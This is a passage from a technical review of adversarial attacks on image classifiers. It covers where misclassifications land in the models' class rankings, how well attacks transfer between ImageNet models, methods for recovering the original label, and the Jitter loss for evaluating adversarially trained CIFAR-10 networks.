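Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues treat this as a failure, because their attacker is a person who perturbs a photograph before posting it so that software can't tell it shows, say, a hospital. A new label that already ranked near the original one does little to hide it. They tested JSMA, an attack that changes a small number of pixels, and aimed it at whichever class needed the smallest change. ResNet-18 failed to rank the true class first in 85.3% of photographs with the attack, compared with 45.4% without it. But the true class was missing from the top five in only 16.4% of photographs with the attack,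 barely more than the 15.6% without it.

But untargeted attacks can also push the true class out of the top five. In the 2020 study, untargeted FGSM reduced ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy to 15.7%. In the later study, an attack of the same name on the same kind of network reduced it only to 64.06%. The photographs differed, but top-5 accuracy before the attack was similar, at 86.5% in the 2020 study and 84.98% in the later one. The gap is most plausibly due to when each attack stopped. The 2020 version ran all its steps, and each step lowered the original class further. The later version seems to have stopped soon after the label changed, since the new class had an average probability of only 0.48 on AlexNet. The 64.06% therefore reflects an attacker who stops early, and is a poor guide to how far a longer attack could lower top-5 accuracy.

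### Guessing the original class from the landing class

If attacks on bedrooms usually end in one of a few classes, the new class is evidence about the original. Li and colleagues used this to build a method called PRAC (Prediction Reversal from the Adversarial Class). They split the 36,500 validation photographs into halves, each with the same number from every class, then learned the pattern on one half and tested it on the other.

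1. Attack every photograph in the first half and record its landing class, along with the probabilities the network gave to all classes before the attack.
2. For each landing class $j$, collect the photographs that landed there and average their original probabilities.
3. For a new photograph that the same attack has moved to class $j$, guess the class with the highest average, or list the five highest.

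With $N_j$ photographs landing in class $j$, the score for original class $k$ is

$$s_j(k) = \frac{1}{1+N_j}\Big(\frac{1}{365} + \sum_{x \text{ landing in } j} p_k(x)\Big)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for the unperturbed photograph $x$. The term 1/365 acts as one extra photograph about which nothing is known, so that every class gets the same score if nothing landed in $j$.

Suppose an attack changed the label of three photographs to "hospital room". The classifier originally labeled two of them "nursing home", with probabilities 0.50 and 0.45, and gave "bedroom" 0.05 for each. It labeled the third "bedroom" at 0.50 and gave "nursing home" 0.05. Nursing home then scores 0.25 and bedroom 0.15, so the guess for the original class is nursing home. But if the classifier originally gave "hospital room" 0.40 for all three photographs, hospital room scores 0.30 and beats both.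 This must happen often, because the new label was usually the runner-up. Hospital room can't be the original class if the label changed, so a sensible implementation would exclude it, but the formula in the paper doesn't.

The simplest alternative to PRAC is to count which original classes most often led to $j$. With five guesses, for untargeted FGSM on ResNet-50, counting recovers the network's original answer 37.65% of the time and PRAC 37.70%. PRAC is better at recovering the true class, at 32.82% against 25.32%. The network tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so averaging probabilities gives its mistakes less weight than counting does.

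The table compares PRAC's success on ResNet-50 with the top-5 accuracy of the network itself on the attacked photographs, all in percent.

| Attack | Original class, one guess | Original class, five guesses | True class, five guesses | True class in the network's own top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 18.68 | 44.48 | 36.48 | 82.59 |
| Untargeted FGSM | 16.30 | 37.70 | 32.82 | 64.06 |
| FGSM, random target | 0.31 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 9.30 |
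| FGSM, least likely target | 6.04 | 18.22 | 15.42 | 0.70 |

Random guessing among 364 classes would find the true class 0.27% of the time with one guess and 1.37% with five. PRAC does far better against the untargeted attacks, but the network's top-five list is more useful when it is available. After untargeted FGSM, the list contains the true class about twice as often as PRAC's five guesses do. PRAC makes sense mainly when the system returns a single label or when the attack has pushed the true class out of the top five. Attacks that target the least likely class do push it out, but the target still helps identify the original class because similar scenes share the same few least likely classes.

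A random target gives nothing away, and PRAC falls to chance. (The paper's text puts the one-guess rate for random targets at 0.10% to 0.17%, but those are the networks' accuracies from another column. The retrieval rates are 0.15% to 0.31%.)

The link between original and landing class also weakens when the attack has to reach a higher confidence. On AlexNet, PRAC's five guesses contained the original class in 37.34% of cases when untargeted FGSM only had to change the label. This fell to 24.48% when the new class had to reach a probability of 0.6, and to 21.59% at 0.9. Li and colleagues believe that the attack often can't reach such confidence in the class it would otherwise land in, and moves on to another. This is plausible, and it would mean that real networks differ from the linear example with dog, cat and truck, in which extra steps only made the first landing class more secure. But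 they give no landing ranks for the high-confidence runs, so we don't know how far down the original ranking those attacks landed.

### Repairs that use the scores or the image

A repair that uses all of the classifier's scores has much more information than PRAC, which uses only one label. Li, Xie and colleagues, a separate group, found this on ImageNet in *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019). They trained a small two-layer network to take in the classifier's 1,000 logits and output corrected ones. The training data mixed logits from clean and attacked images so that the network would learn to undo attacks and leave other answers alone. They tested it on 1,000 images that ResNet-50 classified correctly before the attack, and kept the number low mainly because DeepFool is slow.

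When trained on the attack it faced, the correction network recovered the right label for 75.4% of images after PGD, 76.1% after DeepFool and 66.8% after CW. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 3 to 4 percentage points when trained on PGD or DeepFool, and by 17 when trained on CW. The network sometimes worked against other attacks too. It recovered 73.5% of the DeepFool images when trained on CW, and 54.5% of them when trained on PGD. But when trained on DeepFool, it recovered only 19.2% of the CW images and none of the PGD images. So the network didn't learn a general rule for recovering the original label from attacked scores.

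Another result suggests that the attack itself supplies some of the information used in the correction. DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier, had an accuracy of 74.47% on clean images and 88.29% on images attacked with PGD and then corrected. Restoring the classifier's original predictions can't explain an accuracy higher than it had on clean images. But PGD uses the true label to compute its gradient, and it lowers that label's score even when the classifier was already wrong. The correction network may have learned to identify the class whose score PGD had lowered. Li, Xie and colleagues compare this to label leaking, a known effect in which a network trained on attacked images learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. Recovery rates measured this way could overstate how well the correction would work against an attacker who doesn't know the true label.

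Another way to recover the original label is to attack the image again. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) applies an untargeted attack to the already attacked image until its label changes, and takes the new label as the original one. An attack that looks for a small perturbation leaves the image just outside the boundary of its original class, so the smallest change that alters the label again usually restores the original. For iterated FGSM on the ImageNet classifier VGG-19, the first perturbation had an average $L_2$ length of 0.235, and a second attack with DeepFool needed less than 0.001 to undo the label change. Across seven untargeted attacks and three image datasets, this method recovered the original label in more than 90% of cases.

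Morimoto and colleagues then chose the landing rank themselves, by aiming attacks at the second, third, fourth and fifth class of the original ranking. On ImageNet, with FGSM as the second attack, they found:

| First attack | | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Labels recovered | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| | Average $L_2$ length | 2.35 | 12.46 | 19.41 | 23.60 |
| Iterated FGSM | Labels recovered | 99.7% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
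| | Average $L_2$ length | 0.226 | 0.286 | 0.309 | 0.334 |
| CW | Labels recovered | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
| | Average $L_2$ length | 0.160 | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.201 |

Recovery falls with landing rank for every attack, because the region of a lower-ranked class may not border on the original class, or the second attack may leave it in the wrong direction. Recovery also depends on the attack. FGSM moves in a straight line along one gradient and needs a perturbation ten times as long to reach the fifth class as to reach the runner-up, so it ends up far from the kind of images the classifier was trained on. CW reaches the fifth class with a perturbation only 26% longer. At least the next three classes after the runner-up are therefore not much harder for CW to reach, though an observer could easily conclude that they were, because an untargeted CW attack on these images might well land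 on the runner-up most of the time.

The method also assumes that something else has already identified the image as attacked. Running the second attack on a clean image creates an error. When Morimoto and colleagues added an existing detector to an ImageNet classifier, it wrongly flagged about 12% of clean images, and the repair then gave those images new labels.

Such repairs need tests against attackers who know of them. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, note that detectors often fail once the attacker knows the detector, and Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences of various kinds. Li, Xie and colleagues found that the correction network relies heavily on the scores of about ten classes, especially "manhole cover", whatever the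 image shows, which gives an attacker an obvious place to start. Lowering those ten logits by 20 made the correction fail almost every time. They changed the logits directly, whereas an attacker would have to produce the same change by altering pixels within a budget.

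## ImageNet: attacks built on one model and tried on another

The attackers in the Places365 experiments had white-box access. Companies usually keep the parameters of their commercial models private, so an attacker may have to build the attack on a surrogate model and transfer it to the victim. Ozbulak and colleagues recorded which wrong classes the victim predicts when such attacks succeed on ImageNet.

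Ozbulak and colleagues used five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Large), which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They kept the 19,025 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images that all seven models classified correctly. They attacked these images with PGD (50 steps, a perturbation limit of 38/255) and CW (a margin $\kappa$ of 20), then tested whether images perturbed on one model fooled the others.

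Each attack aimed at one wrong class on the surrogate. Transfer is targeted if the victim also predicts that class, and untargeted if it predicts some other wrong class. The researchers describe the success rate of targeted transfer on ImageNet as "abysmally lower" than that of untargeted transfer, so nearly all the wrong predictions they counted should be untargeted. The perturbed images came from an earlier study by three of the same researchers, and they don't explain how that study picked the targets.

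### Where the victims' predictions landed

PGD fooled a victim model 173,549 times and CW did so 115,695 times, for a total of 289,244. If the count covers every pairing of a surrogate with another model, there were about 1.6 million attempts, and 18% of them succeeded. In that case, a single photograph can appear up to 84 times in the results and appears 15 times on average, so the resulting predictions are far from independent.

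The victim model's new prediction had ranked second or third on the unperturbed photograph in 59.6% of cases, and second to fifth in 71.1%. A random choice among the 999 wrong classes would give 0.2% and 0.4%. On average, second and third place each accounted for about 30% of cases, fourth and fifth for about 6% each, and the remaining 995 classes for about 0.03% each. The paper plots the second-place share for each class but gives no overall figure.

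Ozbulak and colleagues' count of top-five landings doesn't match their tables. The text gives 215,717, which would be 74.6% of the total. The tables give 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for CW, which together make about 205,650 landings, or 71.1%. They probably meant to write 205,717.

The share varies a good deal between models. The table covers photographs of living things (nearly all of them animals) and of man-made objects, which together account for 93% of the landings. The models listed appear to be the ones the attacks were tried on.

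| Victim | Living things: landings | 2nd to 5th | Objects: landings | 2nd to 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 23,841 | 86.8% | 18,149 | 83.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 41,266 | 75.4% | 35,748 | 71.0% |
| VGG-16 | 25,580 | 68.7% | 20,329 | 66.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 17,487 | 70.8% | 12,887 | 69.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16,477 | 75.3% | 14,699 | 71.5% |
| ViT-Base | 13,952 | 55.6% | 10,771 | 56.2% |
| ViT-Large | 9,018 | 62.0% | 7,374 | 63.2% |

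The two transformers were the hardest to fool, and their errors landed outside the top five most often. By the time a harder model misclassifies an image, the attack may have changed the image heavily and so moved more of the ranking, but Ozbulak and colleagues don't test this. AlexNet is at the other end, with about 85% of its errors inside the top five, although it had the lowest share of the three networks under untargeted FGSM on Places365. The share therefore depends on the data and the attack as well as the network.

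### How an attack on a distant class ends nearby

It may seem odd that attacks aimed at a chosen class mostly ended in the victim's own neighbouring classes. A targeted attack lowers $-\ln p_t$ for its target $t$. By the same calculation as for untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10, the direction it follows is

$$\sum_{j \neq t} p_j\,(\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_j)$$

As long as the surrogate is confident in the true class $y$, this is nearly $\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y$. The attack raises the target's score and lowers the true class's score, weighting both equally. CW does the same at the start, when the true class is the highest-scoring class other than the target. The two effects may not transfer equally well to the victim.

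In the Samoyed photograph, with ResNet-18 as the victim and "airliner" as the target, Arctic fox starts 2.96 logits behind Samoyed. Assume airliner starts about 11 behind, where a class with an average share of the probability outside the top five would be. Suppose a perturbation computed on a surrogate lowers ResNet-18's score for Samoyed by 3.2, raises its score for airliner by 4 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Arctic fox is now 0.24 ahead of Samoyed, while airliner is still 3.8 behind Samoyed. The attacker has failed to get airliner but has caused an error with a landing rank of 2.

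The example assumes that the target gains about as much as the true class loses. If the target's gain transfers less well than the true class's loss, near landings become even more likely. But three choices in the experiment may also have influenced the 71% figure.

Ozbulak and colleagues checked after every iteration whether the photograph fooled the models, and stopped the attack when it did or when the iterations ran out. Taken literally, this means they recorded the first wrong class the victim model predicted. In the Samoyed example, a longer attack might eventually have raised airliner above Arctic fox, but the experiment would have stopped once the model predicted Arctic fox. An attacker without query access can't check the victim's predictions and would have to choose the number of steps without knowing when the attack had succeeded. The share of near landings could well be lower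 for an attacker who always runs all 50 steps.

The effect of the selection of photographs is harder to assess. A photograph that AlexNet and six other models all classify correctly probably shows one clear object, so the classes ranked just below the true one are likely to be lookalikes. In a cluttered photograph, they may be other things in the picture. A victim that no longer recognizes the true class would be more likely to predict a lookalike, which would make near landings more common in this sample than elsewhere. But the true class also has a long lead in a clear photograph, and an attack strong enough to overcome that lead may disturb the rest of the ranking. Landing ranks for photographs that only some of the models classified correctly could show which effect is larger, but the selection removed those photographs.

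A budget of 38/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 15% of its range. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows an $L_2$ distance of up to 58, compared with 12 for the common budget of 8/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that high untargeted transfer even at 16/255 may come from plain damage to the image, which lowers any model's accuracy whether or not the models share a weakness. Their main recommended test uses untargeted attacks at 4/255 on images that every model classifies correctly. Ozbulak and colleagues also used only images that all their models classified correctly, but allowed more than nine times that budget.

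Ozbulak and colleagues don't report a comparison with random noise of the same size, which would be useful. If noise moved Samoyeds to Arctic fox as often as the attacks did, the 71% would mostly reflect how classifiers fail on damaged photographs. Still, the budget is less worrying than it looks, because it is a maximum, and an attack that stops at its first success may use much less. CW, which has no such cap and is designed to keep the perturbation small, also produced almost the same share of near landings as PGD.

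### Neighbours in rank and neighbours in meaning

An Arctic fox is close to a Samoyed both in the classifier's ranking and in meaning. Ozbulak and colleagues measured these two kinds of closeness separately. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning into nested groups, such as "canine" within "mammal". For each group, the researchers counted how often the classifier still placed a perturbed image in the group of its true class. The rates for a random wrong class in this table follow from the sizes of the groups.

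| Group | Classes | Stayed in the group | Random wrong class | Landed 2nd to 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Motor vehicle | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% | 79.3% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

After an attack, the victim model nearly always still classified images of dogs and foxes as canines. It classified images of mechanisms as mechanisms in only 45 of 2,814 cases, hardly more often than chance, but almost two thirds of the mechanism images landed in its top five classes. Across all the groups in the paper, the share landing in the top five ranges from 60% to just over 80%, while the share staying in the same group ranges from 1.6% to over 90%.

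This is probably because WordNet can group objects by function, while a classifier can use only their appearance. Two mechanisms may look nothing alike, so the classes ranked just below a mechanism are presumably objects with a similar shape or objects photographed in similar places. The feline group is about as small as the mechanism group, but its members do resemble each other, and half of the attacked feline images were still classified as felines.

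The two measures also differ for dogs. When attacks changed the prediction for a canine image, the new prediction was another canine 84.6% of the time but was in the top five only 75.7% of the time. At least 8.9% of the new predictions were therefore canines outside the top five.

ImageNet has an unusually large number of dogs. Attacks on canines succeeded more often than average, so canines make up 13% of the source photographs but 18% of the successful attacks. In 45,089 cases, 16% of all successful attacks, the prediction moved from one canine class to another. A dataset with a single class for all canines wouldn't count these as errors. The attacks would have had to continue until the victim model predicted something else, and nobody knows which classes it would have predicted.

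### When is a wrong label a success for the attacker?

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many untargeted successes on ImageNet are plausible misclassifications. They argue that researchers study adversarial attacks because of the threat to security, and that mistaking one brown dog breed for another is hardly the same kind of failure as misreading a road sign and causing an accident. The usual success rate counts each as one error. They want researchers to also look at which classes the predictions move to and at the class hierarchy, so that a high success rate built on confusions between dog breeds isn't mistaken for a serious threat.

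This is a convincing criticism of the success rate, but a less convincing reason to discount the attacks themselves. All seven models had classified every one of these photographs correctly, so they would not have made the errors without the perturbation, however plausible the new labels look. A label can also be in the top five without being plausible to a person, as the mechanisms show.

The harm in confusing similar classes also depends on how the classifier is used. ImageNet has 17 classes of snake, including the harmless garter snake and the venomous Indian cobra. The classifier labeled attacked snake images as another snake 53.1% of the time, and 77.1% landed in the top five. Such an error is trivial in a general photo library, but it is what an attacker would want in an app that tells hikers whether a snake is dangerous.

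The road sign example even counts against the argument. Every class of a road-sign classifier is a road sign, so reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 would count as a mild error under the hierarchy. Any discount for confusing similar classes has to be based on the consequences of the confusion, which neither WordNet nor the classifier's ranking contains.

### Transfer attackers who need a particular class

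An attacker who needs a model to classify an image as an airliner gains nothing if the model classifies it as an Arctic fox. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) tested how often such targeted attacks succeed, varying the target's rank. They used 1,000 photographs prepared for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, each with an assigned target class, and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

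The attack is an iterated form of FGSM with three additions, all meant to keep the perturbation from overfitting the surrogate. It accumulates gradients from earlier steps (momentum), smooths each gradient across neighbouring pixels, and sometimes resizes and pads the image at random before computing the gradient. The random resizing helped most. The other two made little difference to targeted transfer when used alone.

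Zhao and colleagues compared three losses: cross-entropy; Po+Trip, an earlier loss designed for targeted attacks; and the negative of the target's logit, the simplest of the three. The table gives the percentage of images on which the victim model predicted the target, grouped by the target's rank on the unperturbed image.

| Target's rank | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
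| 10th | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| 200th | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1,000th | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

Classes further down the victim's ranking are harder to reach whichever loss the attacker uses, but with the logit loss the victim predicted its lowest-ranked class for more than half of the images. The attacker had no access to the victim's gradients or outputs, and the budget was less than half of what Ozbulak and colleagues allowed. Zhao and colleagues don't name the models behind these figures, but they probably attacked DenseNet-121 from ResNet-50, because the results for middle ranks are close to what they got for that pair with the assigned targets. That pair was also the most favourable to the attacker of the twelve they tried.

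Which loss works best depends on the target class's rank. If only the runner-up were tested as a target, cross-entropy would look like the strongest loss, with 89.9% success, but for the last class it succeeds less than half as often as the logit loss. The choice of loss matters little unless the attacker needs a class far down the ranking, so testing with a weak loss can greatly understate how far down an attacker can move a prediction.

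Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's logit is $-(1 - p_t)$, which shrinks toward zero as the surrogate becomes confident in the target. The logit loss keeps a derivative of $-1$ throughout. This can't be the whole explanation, because their attack divides each gradient by its length and then uses only the sign of the accumulated result. A gradient that only became shorter would lead to the same steps, apart from rounding errors.

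The direction probably matters too. The logit loss follows only $\nabla_x z_t$, while cross-entropy, as the formula for the Samoyed example shows, puts as much weight on lowering the target's rivals on the surrogate as on raising the target. Lowering the true class may be enough if the target is the victim's runner-up, but when the target is in last place, 998 other classes also rank above it, and one of them takes first place instead. A further test by Zhao and colleagues supports this. The CW loss, which pushes down the strongest rival, transferred consistently worse than the logit loss, and they suggest that pushing down the rival interferes with raising the target.

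Taking more steps also helped. When attacks using the logit loss were built on ResNet-50 and tried on DenseNet-121, they reached the assigned target on 29.3% of images after 20 steps and on 72.5% after 300. Untargeted attacks converge in far fewer steps, and earlier researchers had used the same 20 or fewer for targeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues believe this is largely why researchers had thought targeted transfer was nearly impossible.

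Success also depends heavily on the pair of models. With 300 steps and the logit loss, attacks built on ResNet-50 succeeded 62.7% of the time on VGG-16 but only 9.4% of the time on Inception-v3, a network with an unusual structure. Attacks built on VGG-16 succeeded 0.9% of the time on Inception-v3. An attacker can compensate by using several surrogates at once. In a test with ten target classes, perturbations computed on four ResNets reached the target on DenseNet-121 for 99.4% of images at 16/255 and for 92.6% at 8/255, which is about a fifth of the budget in the landing-rank experiment.

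When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size and started from random noise, the images began to show recognisable features of the target class. They infer that targeted transfer depends on features that different models share and people can see, whereas an untargeted attack can also succeed by disturbing features that mean nothing to people. This would explain why attacks aimed at other classes land near the original class. On this account, damage to the evidence for "Samoyed" carries over to most models, but evidence for "airliner" carries over only if the image contains something like an airliner.

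Zhao and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. They perturbed 100 images using four surrogates, without querying the service. With the logit loss, the true label disappeared from the list for 51 images, and the target appeared anywhere in the list for 18. The logit attack therefore removed the true label without introducing the target for at least 33 images. With cross-entropy, the true label also disappeared for 51 images, so the two losses had the same untargeted success rate, but the target appeared for only 7.

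### Targeted transfer in recent tests

Stronger attacks have since raised the rates. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many published attacks on the same 1,000 photographs, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps. These are the percentages of images that reached the assigned target for each of four attacks.

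| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| CFM | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 0.2 |
| Everywhere | 64.2 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| L2T | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 84.3 | 0.2 |

Swin is another vision transformer. CFM mixes features of other, clean images into the surrogate's inner layers during the attack, and Everywhere attacks many small regions of the image at once. L2T changes the image in various ways before computing each gradient. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, but it matches or beats Everywhere on every model in the table from Wang, Ge and colleagues, who call Everywhere the state of the art.

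The tests are recent but use older models. VGG-16 dates from 2014 and Swin from 2021, and comparable figures for newer image classifiers are hard to find. The set-up also affects the results. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate in both cases, the logit attack reached its target on VGG-16 for 62.7% of images in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues but only 22.8% here. Even on ResNet-50 itself, it reached its target here for only 57.2% of images. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend newly released ResNet weights that resist attacks better, which may partly explain the lower figures.

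On the adversarially trained model, every targeted attack except OPS reached its target at most 0.3% of the time. OPS is listed at 45.2%. In the untargeted tests, attacks on that model typically succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, so the OPS figure may be an untargeted rate entered in the wrong table.

Weak and strong attacks differ greatly in how often they reach their target class. In *The Scissors Effect* (2026), a basic momentum attack from ResNet-50, with random targets and the same budget, reached its target on the Swin-B model for 0.2% of images, where guessing would give 0.1%. L2T reached 84.3% on a Swin model under broadly similar conditions. Changing the surrogate also helps. With an adversarially trained surrogate, the basic attack reached 2.7% on Swin-B and 5.2% on Inception-v3.

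Refining a finished perturbation can also improve it. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adds a fine-tuning stage to a cross-entropy attack built on ResNet-50. With random targets, this raised the attack's success rate from 44.9% to 66.3% on DenseNet-121 and from 3.9% to 13.6% on Inception-v3.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that most attacks achieve almost no targeted transfer at the small budget of 4/255, so they advise against using that budget as a main test. Success also varies between images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimates how likely an attack is to transfer for individual images. For targeted transfer, the average was 0.02 and no image was above 0.6. A transfer attacker who needs a particular photograph to be classified as a particular class therefore has much worse prospects than the best averages suggest.

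Nobody seems to have repeated the count of landing ranks with these stronger attacks, and the recent tests don't record where the victim's prediction went when the target failed to transfer. For L2T on Swin, the published success rate still limits how many predictions could have landed in the top five. The attack moved 84% of the images to their assigned targets, and if those targets are spread roughly evenly over the ranking, almost none of them were in the top five. Even if all the remaining images landed in the top five, the share would be about 16%, compared with 71% in the 2021 count.

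## Adversarially trained classifiers: failures that confidence rankings miss

Most of the landing ranks so far come from ordinarily trained networks, on which a white-box attacker can change nearly every prediction. Most published adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks still classify around half the test images correctly under attacks with a budget of 8/255. The choice of target class matters more on these networks, because the budget may be too small to reach the runner-up but large enough to reach another class. An untargeted attack that moves toward the runner-up then fails, and the evaluator wrongly counts the image as robust.

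### Which images fail, and into which classes

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, examined 19 published CIFAR-10 networks, all trained to resist attack. They attacked the networks with 100 steps of untargeted APGD, using white-box access and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. APGD is the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, and it adjusts its own step size. For the 17 most robust networks, they counted how many misclassified each of the 10,000 test images. All 17 withstood the attack on 3,319 images, and all 17 failed on 2,471. The other 4,210 images fooled only some of the networks.

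On average, the 17 networks classified 56% of the attacked images correctly, so if they had failed independently of each other, we would expect less than one image in either extreme group. Both groups are far larger than that, so whether an attack succeeds evidently depends a great deal on the image. But the 2,471 probably include some images that the networks misclassified without any attack, and a different attack might succeed on some of the 3,319.

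Images of planes, cars, horses, ships and trucks often withstood the attack, while those of birds, cats, deer and dogs mostly did not. The errors were mainly confusions between paired classes, in both directions: cat and dog, car and truck, plane and ship, deer and frog, deer and bird. Some of these pairs look alike, but Schwinn and colleagues point out that others, such as plane and ship, mainly share a background.

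Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, tested the influence of the background by adversarially training a network on MNIST handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where some digits shared a colour. Under attack with a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network confused digits that shared a background. On clean digits, the background had much less influence.

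They then replaced the background of all 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set with white. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%. The number of cats that the network classified as dogs fell from 254 to 136, but the number it classified as planes rose from 34 to 76. So the class that an attacked image ends up in depends partly on its background.

### Jitter: rescaled outputs and added noise

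Schwinn and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks are weaker than they could be because they concentrate on so few classes. They designed a loss called Jitter to make an attack try more of them. It starts by rescaling the logits $z$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{10\,z}{\max_i |z_i|}\Big)$$

Suppose one network gives dog, cat and truck the logits 4, 3 and 1, a second gives them 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, and a third gives them 400, 300 and 100. All three rank the classes identically. Without rescaling, the second network gives each class a probability of about a third, and the third gives dog a probability of almost 1, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. After rescaling, all three networks give dog 0.92, cat 0.08 and truck 0.0005.

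The attack then increases the distance between these probabilities and the correct answer $Y$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, after adding fresh random noise $n$ at every step:

$$L = \|\hat{p} + n - Y\|_2$$

Once the image is misclassified, the attack divides this loss by the size of the perturbation, so further steps also shrink the perturbation. It keeps a new version only if the network still misclassifies it. The average $L_2$ length of Jitter's perturbations was 0.19, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the other losses.

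The gradient shows how the noise spreads the attack over more classes. If we write $r = \hat{p} + n - Y$ and treat the rescaling factor as fixed, the weight of class $j$ is proportional to $\hat{p}_j\,(r_j - \sum_i r_i \hat{p}_i)$. Suppose the rescaled probabilities are 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for truck. Without noise, cat gets ten times truck's weight, so this loss favours the runner-up even more than cross-entropy, where the factor is five. If the noise adds 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to truck and takes 0.2 from cat, cat gets only 2.5 times truck's weight for that step. The next step draws new noise and may favour cat again.

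Schwinn and colleagues found that the same noise does not help with the cross-entropy loss. That loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so noise normally changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

They compared Jitter with three other losses: cross-entropy, the loss based on the Carlini-Wagner attack, and DLR, which Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack. DLR divides the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying every logit by a constant doesn't change it. With 100 steps of APGD at 8/255, Jitter gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 networks. Its median lead over the next best loss was about half a percentage point, but on a network by Jin and Rinard, accuracy was 7.54% with Jitter and 21.33% with DLR, the next best.

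Schwinn and colleagues chose the amount of noise for each network by trying five values on 100 images. One value was zero, so Jitter's 19 wins don't mean that noise helped on 19 networks.

### What the noise contributes

To separate the parts of Jitter, Schwinn and colleagues added them one at a time in attacks on the Jin and Rinard network.

| Loss used in the attack | Accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
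|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34 | |
| Cross-entropy, rescaled | 18.29 | 34.05 |
| Distance to the correct answer, rescaled | 18.13 | 0.16 |
| The same with noise | 7.54 | 10.59 |

Rescaling accounts for about three quarters of the total drop and noise for almost all the rest. However, noise accounts for 10.59 of the 13.79 points by which Jitter beats DLR, which is already unaffected by the scale of the logits.

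This is a single, unusual network. Its logits are close to zero and it never gives any class a probability above 0.51, which is why Schwinn and colleagues single it out as hard to evaluate. Rescaling should matter less on networks with ordinary logits. Tian and colleagues tested rescaling without noise by multiplying the logits by a constant during a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, 1.7 points on one trained with TRADES, and 10.3 points on one trained with hypersphere embedding, which produces very even probabilities.

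The largest gain in the table comes from rescaling, which seems to work by concentrating the attack on the leading wrong class. Jitter was meant to do the opposite and make the attack try more classes. Without rescaling, when logits are close to zero, the cross-entropy attack pulls towards all the wrong classes about equally. In the example with logits of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, cat has only 1.02 times truck's weight, and rescaling raises that to about 148 times.

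The evidence that the noise leads to a greater variety of new classes comes from another network, by Ding and colleagues. Schwinn and colleagues marked every combination of true class and new class that occurred at least once. Attacks with Jitter produced considerably more combinations than attacks with DLR or with the same loss without noise. But a combination is marked even if it occurs for only one image in 1,000, and an attack that succeeds more often will produce more combinations anyway.

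Noise could also help an attack find a better route to the same class. On the network by Ding and colleagues, moving in a straight line from the clean image to the one attacked by Jitter typically made almost no progress toward misclassification at first. The average loss crossed into misclassification after 63% of the distance, compared with 42% for cross-entropy. An attack that always takes the steepest direction would miss such a perturbation, whichever class it leads to.

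*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives another reason to suspect the attack's route. In a single PGD run that started from the clean image without noise, alternating cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and alternating it with DLR did so by 1.39 points. More random starts don't seem to substitute for noise, since five runs of 200 steps with DLR did worse than one run of 100 steps with Jitter on all 19 networks.

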